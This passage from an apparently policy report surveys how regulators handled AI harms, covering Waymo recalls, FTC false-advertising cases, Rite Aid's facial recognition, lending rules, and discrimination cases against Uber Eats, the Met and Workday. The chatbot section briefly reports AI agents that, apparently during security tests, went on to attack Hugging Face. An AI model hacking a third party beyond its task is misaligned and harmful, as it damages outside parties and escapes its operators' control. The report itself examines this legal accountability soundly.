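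The same kind of mistake happened again in the autumn. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Another Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get past police officers who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to ban it from California's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, where the DMV has no authority (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police gave hand signals.

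Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the school bus or closed-lane incidents, and it says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The five recalls are therefore evidence that the regulator hears about mistakes before anyone is hurt, but a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are. In two cases, the first repair failed.

### Why cars produced more cases than workplaces

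Regulators have done more about AI in cars. Prior approval, compulsory incident reports, recall powers and visible harm could each explain why. The table compares the first three.

| Field | Check before sale or use | Compulsory reports | Action against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplaces (Great Britain) | Usually only the employer's own risk assessment | Serious injuries, with no question about software | Notices to suppliers of unsafe work equipment |
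| Medical devices (US) | FDA clearance, mostly by comparison with an older product | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Recall |
| Cars (US) | Maker's own certification; California also requires a permit for driverless cars | Crashes, including whether an automated system was on | Recall; limits on a California permit |

The power to require approval in advance explains the least about what regulators did. NHTSA lacks that power, yet it has overseen the clearest series of AI-harm cases of any regulator in this section. The FDA has it, but cleared nearly all of its listed devices by comparing them with older ones. California is a partial exception. Its DMV was able to act two days after the incidents of 9 November because Waymo needs a permit to operate. Being able to change that permit at any time was more useful than a single check at the start would have been.

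Physical harm is not a sufficient explanation either, since warehouse injuries are physical too. The difference may be that a passer-by can recognise a driving mistake, such as a car with an empty driver's seat passing a stopped school bus, and can film it. A warehouse worker's back injury develops over months, may have several causes and doesn't show that software set the pace of work. Like Nadia, the rejected job applicant, a worker with an AI-set target has a harder time than a pedestrian recognising the software's mistake.

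Recall powers matter because a regulator can get every car fixed with one order to the maker and one update. The EHRC has no equivalent power over a discriminatory CV-ranking program. But HSE can already act against suppliers of unsafe work equipment, so a lack of power over makers does not explain why HSE reports no cases in its account of its AI work.

Compulsory reports that identify the automated system are probably the most important difference that a government could copy. They contributed to both of NHTSA's FSD investigations, and Cruise paid a penalty for leaving facts out of a report. The reports also have weaknesses. Three more fatal crashes involving Autopilot or FSD appeared in NHTSA filings in November 2026, but redactions limit what the public can learn from them, according to Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). In June,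 Senator Markey's office (2026) had complained to NHTSA about dangerous gaps in its data on automated vehicles. Reporting is also easier for a few large companies whose cars record extensive data than for a small warehouse whose owner may not know how its software works.

This is the strongest evidence for the existing-law position in the safety record, because an old statute applied to developers without an AI act. But to get the crash reports, NHTSA had to use its powers under the statute to write a reporting order specifically for automated driving. The agency can also loosen that order without asking Congress, and did so in June 2025, when it stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes.

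## What consumer and financial regulators did

NHTSA learns about faulty driving software from compulsory crash reports. Consumer regulators have nothing similar, so they rely on complaints, journalists and companies' advertisements. This probably explains why most AI cases brought by the FTC, the most active of these regulators on AI, have been about false advertising.

### The FTC's cases

Section 5 of the FTC Act has separate tests for deceptive and unfair practices. A company deceives people if it misleads them about something that matters to their decision. It also breaks the law if it makes a factual claim without reasonable evidence, even if the claim later turns out to be true. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

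The deception test suits AI well. If a company advertises its software as 98% accurate, the FTC can ask for the tests behind the figure and may win a case if there are none. In September 2024 it announced five such cases as Operation AI Comply, though the one against Rytr was mainly about what customers could do with the product.

The table lists the main AI cases that the FTC announced between August 2023 and May 2026.

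| Announced | Company | Allegation | Outcome | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Automators AI | False promises of income from AI-run online shops | Ban on selling business opportunities | AI-claims |
| December 2023 | Rite Aid | Facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Five-year ban on facial recognition; deletion of images and algorithms | AI-harm |
| June 2024 | FBA Machine | False promises of income from AI-run online shops | $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended; ban | AI-claims |
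| July 2024 | NGL Labs | False claims about AI moderation, among other charges | $5 million; ban on serving under-18s | AI-claims |
| September 2024 | DoNotPay | Untested "robot lawyer" | $193,000; limits on claims | AI-claims |
| September 2024 | Ascend Ecom | False promises of income from AI tools | Limits on claims | AI-claims |
| September 2024 | Ecommerce Empire Builders | False promises of income from AI-run shops | Ban; assets handed over for refunds | AI-claims |
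| September 2024 | Rytr | AI tool that could write fake reviews | Order, which the FTC set aside in December 2025 | AI-harm |
| November 2024 | Evolv | Unsupported claims for a weapons scanner | Limits on claims; some schools could cancel contracts | AI-claims |
| December 2024 | IntelliVision | Unsupported claim that facial recognition was free of bias | Limits on claims | AI-claims |
| January 2025 | accessiBe | False claim that AI made websites accessible to disabled people | $1 million | AI-claims |
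| March 2025 | Click Profit | False promises of income from AI-run shops | More than $20 million in judgments | AI-claims |
| March 2025 | Cleo AI | Misleading claims about cash advances, with amounts set by AI | $17 million | Borderline |
| April 2025 | Workado | AI-text detector advertised as 98% accurate | Limits on claims; notice to customers | AI-claims |
| August 2025 | Air AI | False promises of income and refunds | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; ban | AI-claims |
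| January 2026 (settlement) | Growth Cave | False claim that software automated an online business | $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended; ban | AI-claims |
| May 2026 | Cox Media and two marketing firms | AI "listening" service that did not exist | $930,000 in total | AI-claims |

Fourteen of the 17 cases, or 82%, concerned what a company said its AI could do. Cleo AI is borderline because an AI model set the size of its cash advances, but the FTC's complaint was about advertising and obstacles to cancelling. The table leaves out two 2023 cases, against Amazon over children's voice recordings and against its doorbell company Ring over customers' videos. In both, the FTC objected to how the company kept and used recordings, including to train algorithms. Counting both as AI-harm cases would lower the false-claims share to 74%.

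Lawyers who follow the FTC count its AI cases differently. In *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, Atleson (2025), a former FTC lawyer who led the case against Evolv, counted at least 13 cases about claims for AI or other automated tools from 2023 to August 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), in *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context*, counted the Cox Media case as the thirteenth since 2024, which matches the table. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts unless she included cases in which AI was a side issue.

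### Whom these cases protected

The FTC mostly protected people who bought AI products. DLA Piper noted that seven of the last eight cases up to May 2026 involved claims made to other businesses. In a typical case, Workado advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate, but according to Atleson it was right only about 53% of the time on non-academic text. The FTC's order required the company to notify its customers, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order did not help a freelance writer who lost work because the detector wrongly labelled her articles as machine-written, since she was not a customer.

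Cases about advertising can still make people safer. Evolv sold schools AI scanners to detect weapons. According to the FTC's complaint, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The FTC didn't have to prove that the AI caused the stabbing, because its case was about what Evolv had told buyers. The settlement gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. The FTC also acted against the AI's developer, which is rare in cases about harm from AI.

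The sums in the table can overstate what companies pay. Air AI's operators will pay $50,000 of an $18 million judgment because they could not afford more, according to the trade site CFO Dive. The FTC also takes longer to get money from a company that has broken only the FTC Act. If Cox Media had not settled, the agency would have needed a final order from its own proceedings and then a second case in federal court, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

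The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has also concentrated on false claims. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that contract workers had manually completed the purchases he attributed to AI.

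### The case against Rite Aid

The clearest AI-harm case in the FTC's record concerned Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020 it used facial recognition in hundreds of shops without telling customers. Employees added photographs of suspected shoplifters to a watchlist, and managers told them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", according to the FTC's explanation of its complaint. When the software matched a shopper to a photograph, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most alerts came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

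Many matches were implausible. A single photograph led to more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, led to more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. Employees followed and searched innocent people, accused them in front of their families, and turned some away before they could buy medicine. False matches were more common in shops in Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in white ones, according to the FTC's press release.

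The FTC used the unfairness test. Being searched or sent away without medicine is a substantial injury, and shoppers could not avoid a system they didn't know about. Nor could Rite Aid easily point to benefits, because it had no reasonable basis for thinking that any given alert was right. To show that the company had not taken reasonable care, the FTC listed what it had failed to do:

- consider what would happen to people whom the software wrongly matched;
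- ask whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although one supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification;
- keep blurred photographs off the watchlist;
- train staff to expect false matches;
- track how often matches were wrong.

For this, the FTC needed the contracts, the training materials and the log of alerts, but it did not have to explain how the software compared faces. A regulator can therefore deal with an opaque system by examining how carefully a company chose and supervised it, which supports the view that existing law already covers AI.

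The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company had to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same. If it later uses another automated system that identifies people by their bodies, it must test the system, notify each person it puts on a watchlist, investigate complaints, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. Rite Aid, which was already bankrupt, was not fined.

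The Rite Aid case also supports the critics. Journalists exposed the system in July 2020, but the FTC did not sue until December 2023, long after Rite Aid had switched it off. The FTC did not charge the two companies that supplied the technology. A year later it acted against a facial recognition developer, IntelliVision, but only over its advertising. The FTC's main attempt to hold a developer responsible for what its product might do was the Rytr case, which it later abandoned.

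### Chatbots and the AI companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for children. It used its power to conduct studies, which need not lead to enforcement. Such studies can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. State attorneys general moved faster on chatbots, and eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

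The FTC had meanwhile begun investigating the leading AI developers. Reuters described the investigation as the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An FTC official told Reuters that concern had grown after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The investigation also covers METR, a research group that tests AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

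On the day the states sued OpenAI, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It also planned to make executives testify. The subpoenas don't count as formal actions, but the investigation could become the most important US test of the position that existing law already covers AI. President Trump has said the government can use existing laws against AI companies whose products cause harm.

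The requested marketing material could support the easier case. If a company promised customers safeguards it did not have, the FTC could use the deception test, as it did with Evolv. A case over the hacking itself would be harder because Hugging Face is a business, and the FTC would have to show a substantial injury to consumers, perhaps to people who use the site. It could then argue, as with Rite Aid, that the developer had run a dangerous system without reasonable precautions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests go on to hack someone.

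In a draft policy statement of July 2026, the FTC also proposed a way to apply deception law to a model's answers. Under the draft, a developer could deceive users by designing a model to pursue aims that users would not expect and that the developer has not clearly disclosed. DiResta (2026) explained in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that a false answer would not in itself break the law, but misstating how often the model gives false answers could. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not become an arbiter of truth.

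### Lenders who must give reasons

Before US lenders used AI, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation already required them to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to algorithms in two circulars. In the first, in May 2022, it said that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving those reasons, which is the guidance Chopra and colleagues cited. In the second, in September 2023, it added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest reason on the sample form.

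A lender's model might turn down a freelance musician because people in his profession often repay late. If the lender tells him his income is too low, he may spend a year earning more and get turned down again. The CFPB gave a similar example and said such a notice would probably break the law.

Giving the true reason is harder when a model uses a thousand pieces of data. Lenders often run a second program that compares the applicant with a reference customer, estimates how much each piece of data lowered the applicant's score, and reports the few that lowered it most. The choice of reference customer can change the ranking, so a lender can send a reason that looks precise but is wrong. A regulator would have to check the second program as well as the model.

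The CFPB does not appear to have brought a public case over the reasons given for an AI model's refusals after either circular. It did enforce the same duty when people made the decisions. In November 2023 Citibank agreed to pay $25.9 million over employees who had turned down credit card applicants whose surnames they thought were Armenian, and had then given false reasons. The employees had left messages about what they were doing. In the closest AI case, the student lender Earnest agreed in 2025 to pay the state of Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that covered its AI lending model and its refusal notices.

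The CFPB has used other rules to punish firms for faulty automation. In August 2022 it fined Hello Digit $2.7 million. The company's app used an algorithm to move spare money from customers' bank accounts into savings, and promised that this would never leave them overdrawn. The algorithm sometimes caused overdrafts, and the company did not always refund the fees. The promise made the case easy to prove, but lenders that use models to refuse loans do not normally promise applicants that the models will be right.

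### The CMA's new power

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself whether a firm has broken consumer law, and fine it, without going to court. This should make enforcement much faster. But its first eight investigations under these powers, opened in November 2025, concerned hidden fees and pressure selling by firms such as ticket sites, driving schools and a gym chain.

The CMA appears not to have used the new power in an AI-harm case. It has published two papers on AI agents, one giving guidance to businesses that use them and the other examining how they could help or harm shoppers. The guidance may prevent breaches, but it is only a few months old, and the CMA has not published any measurement of its effect.

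An older case shows why regulators may hesitate to call something an AI case. Fans who bought Oasis tickets from Ticketmaster in 2024 widely believed that an algorithm had raised prices while they queued. The CMA found no evidence of this. The unfair practice was that Ticketmaster had sold cheaper and more expensive standing tickets in separate batches without clearly telling fans in the queue. Ticketmaster promised to give better information.

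The CMA has done more about AI under competition law. In October 2025 it gave Google a special legal status because of its power in search, and that status also covers the AI summaries that appear above search results. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their articles out of those summaries. The status lets the CMA control Google more closely without finding that it broke the law. It mainly helps publishers and rival firms, and a shopper misled by a chatbot would still depend on consumer law.

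### "Wait and see" at the FCA

The FCA has decided not to write rules for AI. It relies mainly on two existing sets of rules. The Consumer Duty has required financial firms since July 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, and a separate regime makes named senior managers personally accountable for parts of a firm's business. If an insurer's pricing model overcharges widows, the insurer is accountable whatever kind of model it used, and a particular executive may be too. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has argued that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. In December 2025 he said the FCA would not pursue a firm every time AI went wrong, but would intervene over egregious failures.

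Existing rules can apply to faulty software. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling Bank £29 million, partly because its automated screening had for years checked customers against only a fraction of the list of people under financial sanctions. The FCA needed only the general duty to have adequate controls, not a rule about screening software. But Starling's system was not AI in any meaningful sense, and the bank found the fault itself. The FCA could also establish what the software had missed by comparing two lists, a method that would not work for a model that sets insurance prices.

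In a January 2026 report, the Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for not doing enough and described their approach as "wait and see". The MPs wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must know about the systems they are responsible for. They also wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests based on AI failures.

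The MPs' strongest example was the Treasury's unused power to designate outside companies, such as cloud and AI suppliers, as critical to the financial system, which would let the regulators supervise them directly. The Treasury has had this power since January 2025, but a year later it had designated no companies. Parliament had already created the power and the decision belonged to ministers, so neither a gap in the law nor the FCA's budget explains the lack of designations.

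Both regulators denied that they were waiting. The FCA said it had already done extensive work to ensure firms could use AI safely, and the Bank pointed to its published assessment of AI risks. A week after the report, the FCA commissioned Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to review how AI could change financial services for ordinary customers over the long term. The FCA also helps firms test AI before or during a launch. These projects show that the regulators were active, but they are all research or support for firms, and the MPs had complained about the protection of customers.

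### DeepSeek's warning in Italy

Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, brought the clearest European consumer case about a chatbot. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it suspected of not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot, like others, sometimes invents facts.

The AGCM acted under the Italian law that implements the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A company breaks that law by leaving out or hiding information that an ordinary consumer needs to make a decision. Someone choosing a chatbot to ask about medicines, for instance, needs to know that its answers may be false. The AGCM did not have to show that any answer had hurt anyone, or work out why the model produced false answers. The Italian law goes further than the FTC's draft statement, under which a developer is at risk mainly if it misrepresents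 how reliable its model is.

The AGCM ended the case around the turn of the year by accepting commitments, without finding a breach. DeepSeek promised clearer warnings in Italian, including one beside the chat window. The commitments are binding, and the AGCM can fine the company up to €10 million if it breaks them, so the case counts as a formal action. It is also one of the few cases in which a consumer regulator got a foreign AI developer to change its product.

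DeepSeek's model may still invent facts as often as before. A warning shifts some responsibility to the user, and people tend to ignore warnings they see every day. DeepSeek could satisfy the law with a one-sentence warning because the law concerns the information given to users. Requiring more accurate answers would take a different legal duty, and it would be hard to write one that covers every question a person might ask.

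The AGCM also enforces competition law, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. No single EU register collects the decisions of national consumer authorities, so others may have taken action that drew less attention abroad. The Italian case is therefore good evidence that existing EU law can apply to a chatbot's developer, but not of how often authorities use it that way.

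### Whether quiet supervision works

Financial regulators can reasonably argue that their small number of formal actions could mean supervision is working. They supervise large firms continuously, and when they find a problem, they can tell the firm to fix it without a public case.

The best evidence for this comes from the CFPB, which in January 2025 published findings from its examinations of unnamed lenders that used AI credit models, some with more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that lenders had not properly checked whether the reasons in their refusal notices were accurate. They directed the lenders to test their methods and to look for alternative models that would do less harm to minority applicants. So the 2022 and 2023 circulars had some effect, although no public case followed. An examiner inside a bank can also find a faulty model before any customer suspects one, which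 the FTC could not do at Rite Aid.

But the CFPB did not report whether the lenders complied or whether refused applicants later got accurate reasons. In Britain, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that 75% of financial firms said they were already using AI, and 46% said they only partly understood it, often because another company had built it. A firm that doesn't understand its model cannot explain the model's faults to its supervisor. These firms were already subject to the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers, so existing law had not yet made them fully understand their systems.

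Publicity also seems to improve compliance. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's press releases about heavily penalised employers. OSHA issued them only for penalties above a threshold, so he could compare cases just above and just below it. Nearby employers in the same industry complied better after a press release, and he estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. A private instruction to one bank cannot have that effect on its competitors. The effect may be smaller for AI, because the study covers physical workplaces, where a manager can see an unguarded machine.

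Public orders do not guarantee good conduct either. When the FTC sued Rite Aid, it also accused the company of breaking a 2010 FTC order about customers' data. Quiet supervision is possible only for regulators with the right to examine firms routinely. The FTC and the CMA have no examiners inside the companies that sell chatbots, so their guidance works mainly on firms that already want to comply.

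The FCA could make its claim easier to check by publishing anonymised findings about AI, as the CFPB did in 2025. These could cover how many models its supervisors examined, what they found wrong, and how many firms had fixed the problem a year later.

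## What equality bodies did

Financial supervisors can examine a lender's model before any customer complains, but equality bodies have no such routine access to employers, police forces or websites. They depend on somebody noticing a problem, and in nearly every well-known AI case under equality law, the first to notice was a worker, job applicant, campaigner or journalist.

### Indirect discrimination in numbers

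Most of these cases concern indirect discrimination, and lawyers usually begin by comparing selection rates. Suppose a retailer's software picks 250 of 1,000 male applicants and 60 of 400 female applicants for interview. The selection rates are 25% for men and 15% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6, so a woman was 60% as likely as a man to get an interview. In Nadia's case, the rates were 30% and 6%, which gives a ratio of 0.2.

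Since 1978 American agencies have treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of disparate impact. British and EU law set no threshold, and the test is whether the rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Either way, a court will want to know whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,400 applicants, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000. If 20 men and 20 women had applied, and five men and three women had succeeded, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily explain the gap.

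The ratio of pass rates can mislead when almost everyone passes. Suppose an app checks couriers' faces when they log in, and 99.5% of white couriers and 97% of Black couriers get through. The ratio is 0.97, which looks harmless. But the app locks out 0.5% of white couriers and 3% of Black couriers, so Black couriers are six times as likely to lose a day's work.

As in Nadia's case, the employer can still win by justifying the difference. Finding good shop staff is a legitimate aim, but the retailer would need evidence that high scorers do the job better. A tribunal would also ask whether a less discriminatory method would work about as well. Suppose the software marks down career breaks, but without that factor it predicts performance almost as accurately and picks 230 men and 80 women. The ratio would rise to 0.87, and the retailer would struggle to defend the original version.

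American job discrimination law applies much the same test in stages. The employer must show that the tool is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant can then win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

### The Uber Eats courier

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The app asked him for selfies, and software compared them with his photograph on file. He often had trouble with these checks. Uber Eats removed him from the app in 2021, citing "continued mismatches" between the pictures, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The company had not told him about the process that led to his suspension or given him an effective way to challenge it.

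*Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reports that he brought claims for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation that October. Uber asked the employment tribunal to dismiss the claims or make him pay a deposit to continue. The tribunal refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed its decision in September 2023. Uber Eats settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, eight months before a 17-day final hearing was due. By then he had his account back, though the EHRC said the company never fully explained why.

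The EHRC and the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) paid for Manjang's case. Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Manjang, a courier, could not have afforded to sue alone. After two and a half years, with solicitors and a barrister, the case was still in its preliminary stages. Stephenson added that Manjang had found it very difficult to know how to get the problem put right, other than by suing.

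The law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) noted that, because the case had settled, no tribunal would test the main question of whether the software was racially biased. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason the courier lost access, and said that people reviewed such decisions. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the union also argued that the number of selfies Uber had demanded amounted to racial harassment. This claim did not depend on the software's accuracy. To decide either claim, a tribunal would have needed figures on how often the app checked couriers of different ethnic groups and how often each group failed.

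A Dutch case over a similar check did reach a ruling. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that her university's exam software failed to detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, decided that her evidence was strong enough to require the university to disprove discrimination. Ten months later it accepted the university's evidence, which included her log-in times, that the software had not put her at a disadvantage, but it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. The case shows that an equality body can resolve a dispute about an opaque system when it has the relevant data.

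### Live facial recognition in London

Police use live facial recognition to compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. On 23 February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, to a photograph of his brother. Officers doubted he was the man they wanted, but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued.

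The Met adopted a new policy in September 2024 and later paid Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* credits the lawsuit with removing broad categories such as "victims" and "associates" from watchlists under the new policy. But in March 2024, two months before the claim, the Met had already decided to review its policy, according to a footnote in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

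The pair then challenged the new policy, and a judge allowed the EHRC to intervene with limited written submissions and a witness statement. The EHRC's chief executive, John Kirkpatrick, said the Met's use of the technology was unlawful, according to Computer Weekly's *UK equality watchdog*. Its lawyers argued that the technology had become more intrusive since the last major case, in 2020. Police now used it more often and with larger watchlists, Local Government Lawyer reported.

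The EHRC's statistician had also analysed the Met's 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. Cameras scanned 1,707,194 faces. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and police positively identified an average of 0.06% of them, or about nine people per deployment.

On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. The only question was whether the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough, and the judges thought it did. The policy lets police use the cameras at crime hotspots or to protect major events, for instance, but not wherever they choose. The judges saw no significant change in the technology since 2020 and rejected the EHRC's argument. Thompson said he would appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*.

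The court never properly considered discrimination. Public bodies must have due regard to equality, but the claimants did not argue that the Metropolitan Police had breached this duty. Their lawyer suggested that police might use live facial recognition cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges said this point was "no more than faintly asserted". The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could be unlawful. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, called the court's limited treatment of discrimination a missed opportunity and noted that the court also did not decide whether the police needed to use the technology at all.

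The EHRC could not change the claimants' arguments, but it has a statutory power to bring its own judicial review. A claim based on the equality duty had already succeeded against facial recognition in 2020, when the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty by never properly checking whether its software was biased by race or sex. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the campaign group Liberty, brought that claim and did not have to prove that the software was biased. A regulator using this argument needs evidence that a force failed to check for bias, which is much easier to get than proof of the bias itself.

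### Two measures of error

The accuracy figures in this dispute come from different systems. Stephenson told the committee that a Home Office report had found false matches of up to 9.9% for Black women. That report covered the software police use to search photographs on the police national database, often after a crime, not the Met's live cameras. At the setting tested, 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database still produced a match, compared with 0.04% for white people.

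Holgate and Farbey gave figures for the live system from the Met's evidence. Between January and early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. The Met then raised the score that triggers an alert, and none of the 453 alerts in the rest of that year was false. From January to 10 October 2025, there were 12 false alerts, and officers did not approach the person in four of those cases. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory at an earlier setting found no statistically significant differences by race or gender, and nobody challenged the tests in court.

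These figures are compatible because one measures false alerts per passer-by and the other measures searches that went wrong. They show why "facial recognition" is too broad a category for a legal finding of bias. The two systems use different algorithms and settings, and a police force can change a setting at any time.

Where police use facial recognition also affects equality. Stephenson said that police in London have used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. If so, innocent people there are scanned more often and face more of the false alerts, even if the system recognises every face equally well.

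### What the EHRC has not done

The EHRC does not appear to have opened a formal investigation or issued an unlawful act notice over AI. It published guidance on AI and the equality duty in September 2022, and has since worked on facial recognition with the Home Office, police forces and the data protection regulator. A member of its compliance team described this work in a witness statement, but Holgate and Farbey did not find her language specific enough to give them a clear picture of what the EHRC had done and achieved.

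The EHRC promised in its 2023–24 business plan to take legal action, where appropriate, for people subjected to unfair AI in recruitment and employment. The main result was the Uber Eats case, which had started in 2021. Funding one person's lawsuit or intervening in someone else's does not count as a formal action.

The EHRC's frozen budget is the obvious explanation, but caution about losing, or a preference for joining a case that others had paid to prepare, would also fit what happened. The EHRC had already done some of the most expensive work. It had the Met's data, a statistician who had analysed it and a chief executive who thought the Met was breaking the law.

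### iTutorGroup's age limits

In the US, the EEOC brought its own case in 2022, when it sued iTutorGroup, three related companies that hired tutors in the US to teach English online to students in China. Their application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified applicants. One of those applicants found out by sending in two applications that were identical except for the date of birth. The application with the more recent date got an interview.

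In August 2023 the companies agreed to pay $365,000, or less than $1,830 for each rejected applicant. They denied wrongdoing but accepted training and monitoring requirements that would apply if they hired in the US again. The settlement is a formal action, and many lawyers and journalists called it the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement. The agency linked the lawsuit to its new initiative on AI.

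This was an AI case only in a loose sense. Someone chose the age limits and typed them in, so the software learned nothing from data and exercised no judgement. It was not AI under the British government's definition, which depends on adaptivity and autonomy. The EEOC also had no need to compare selection rates, because rejecting people for their age is direct discrimination.

The companies were liable whether or not their software was called AI, so a defender of existing law could say the label is irrelevant, as Narayan did about linear regression. But the case is poor evidence that the EEOC could deal with a system that learned to prefer younger people from clues such as graduation dates. With such a system, an applicant who changed one date on a form might see her score move slightly and learn very little.

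### Can a software vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, an American company that sells recruitment software, is testing that harder problem. Mobley is Black, over 40 and has disabilities. He applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools had a disparate impact by race, age and disability.

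Workday would not have been Mobley's employer, so he needed another legal basis for holding it liable. US job discrimination statutes define an employer to include the employer's agents. If a company hands a recruiter the company's usual job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, the recruiter is acting as its agent and can be liable too. Mobley argued that the same should apply to a software provider when the company hands that job to Workday's software.

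In April 2024, the EEOC filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in the lawsuit against Workday. It argued that Workday could be an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) lists the same three possibilities in its account of the lawsuit. The EEOC relied partly on guidance about algorithms that it has since deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

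In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it found candidates for employers. But she accepted that it could be an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explained that it was plausible that customers had delegated their traditional hiring functions to Workday. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's criteria by rote. On that reasoning, a vendor whose program enforced an age limit like iTutorGroup's would probably not be an agent, while a vendor whose program ranks people by its own criteria might be. Whether a tool exercises judgement can therefore matter in law, at least when deciding whether its maker is liable.

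In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join a nationwide age claim. More than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday then argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age. Two federal appeals courts had agreed, HR Dive reported, but neither binds a court in California. Judge Lin let the claims continue in March 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* described the order's effect as "not much, carry on". In the latest ruling, in June, the judge also kept the claims under Californian law because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

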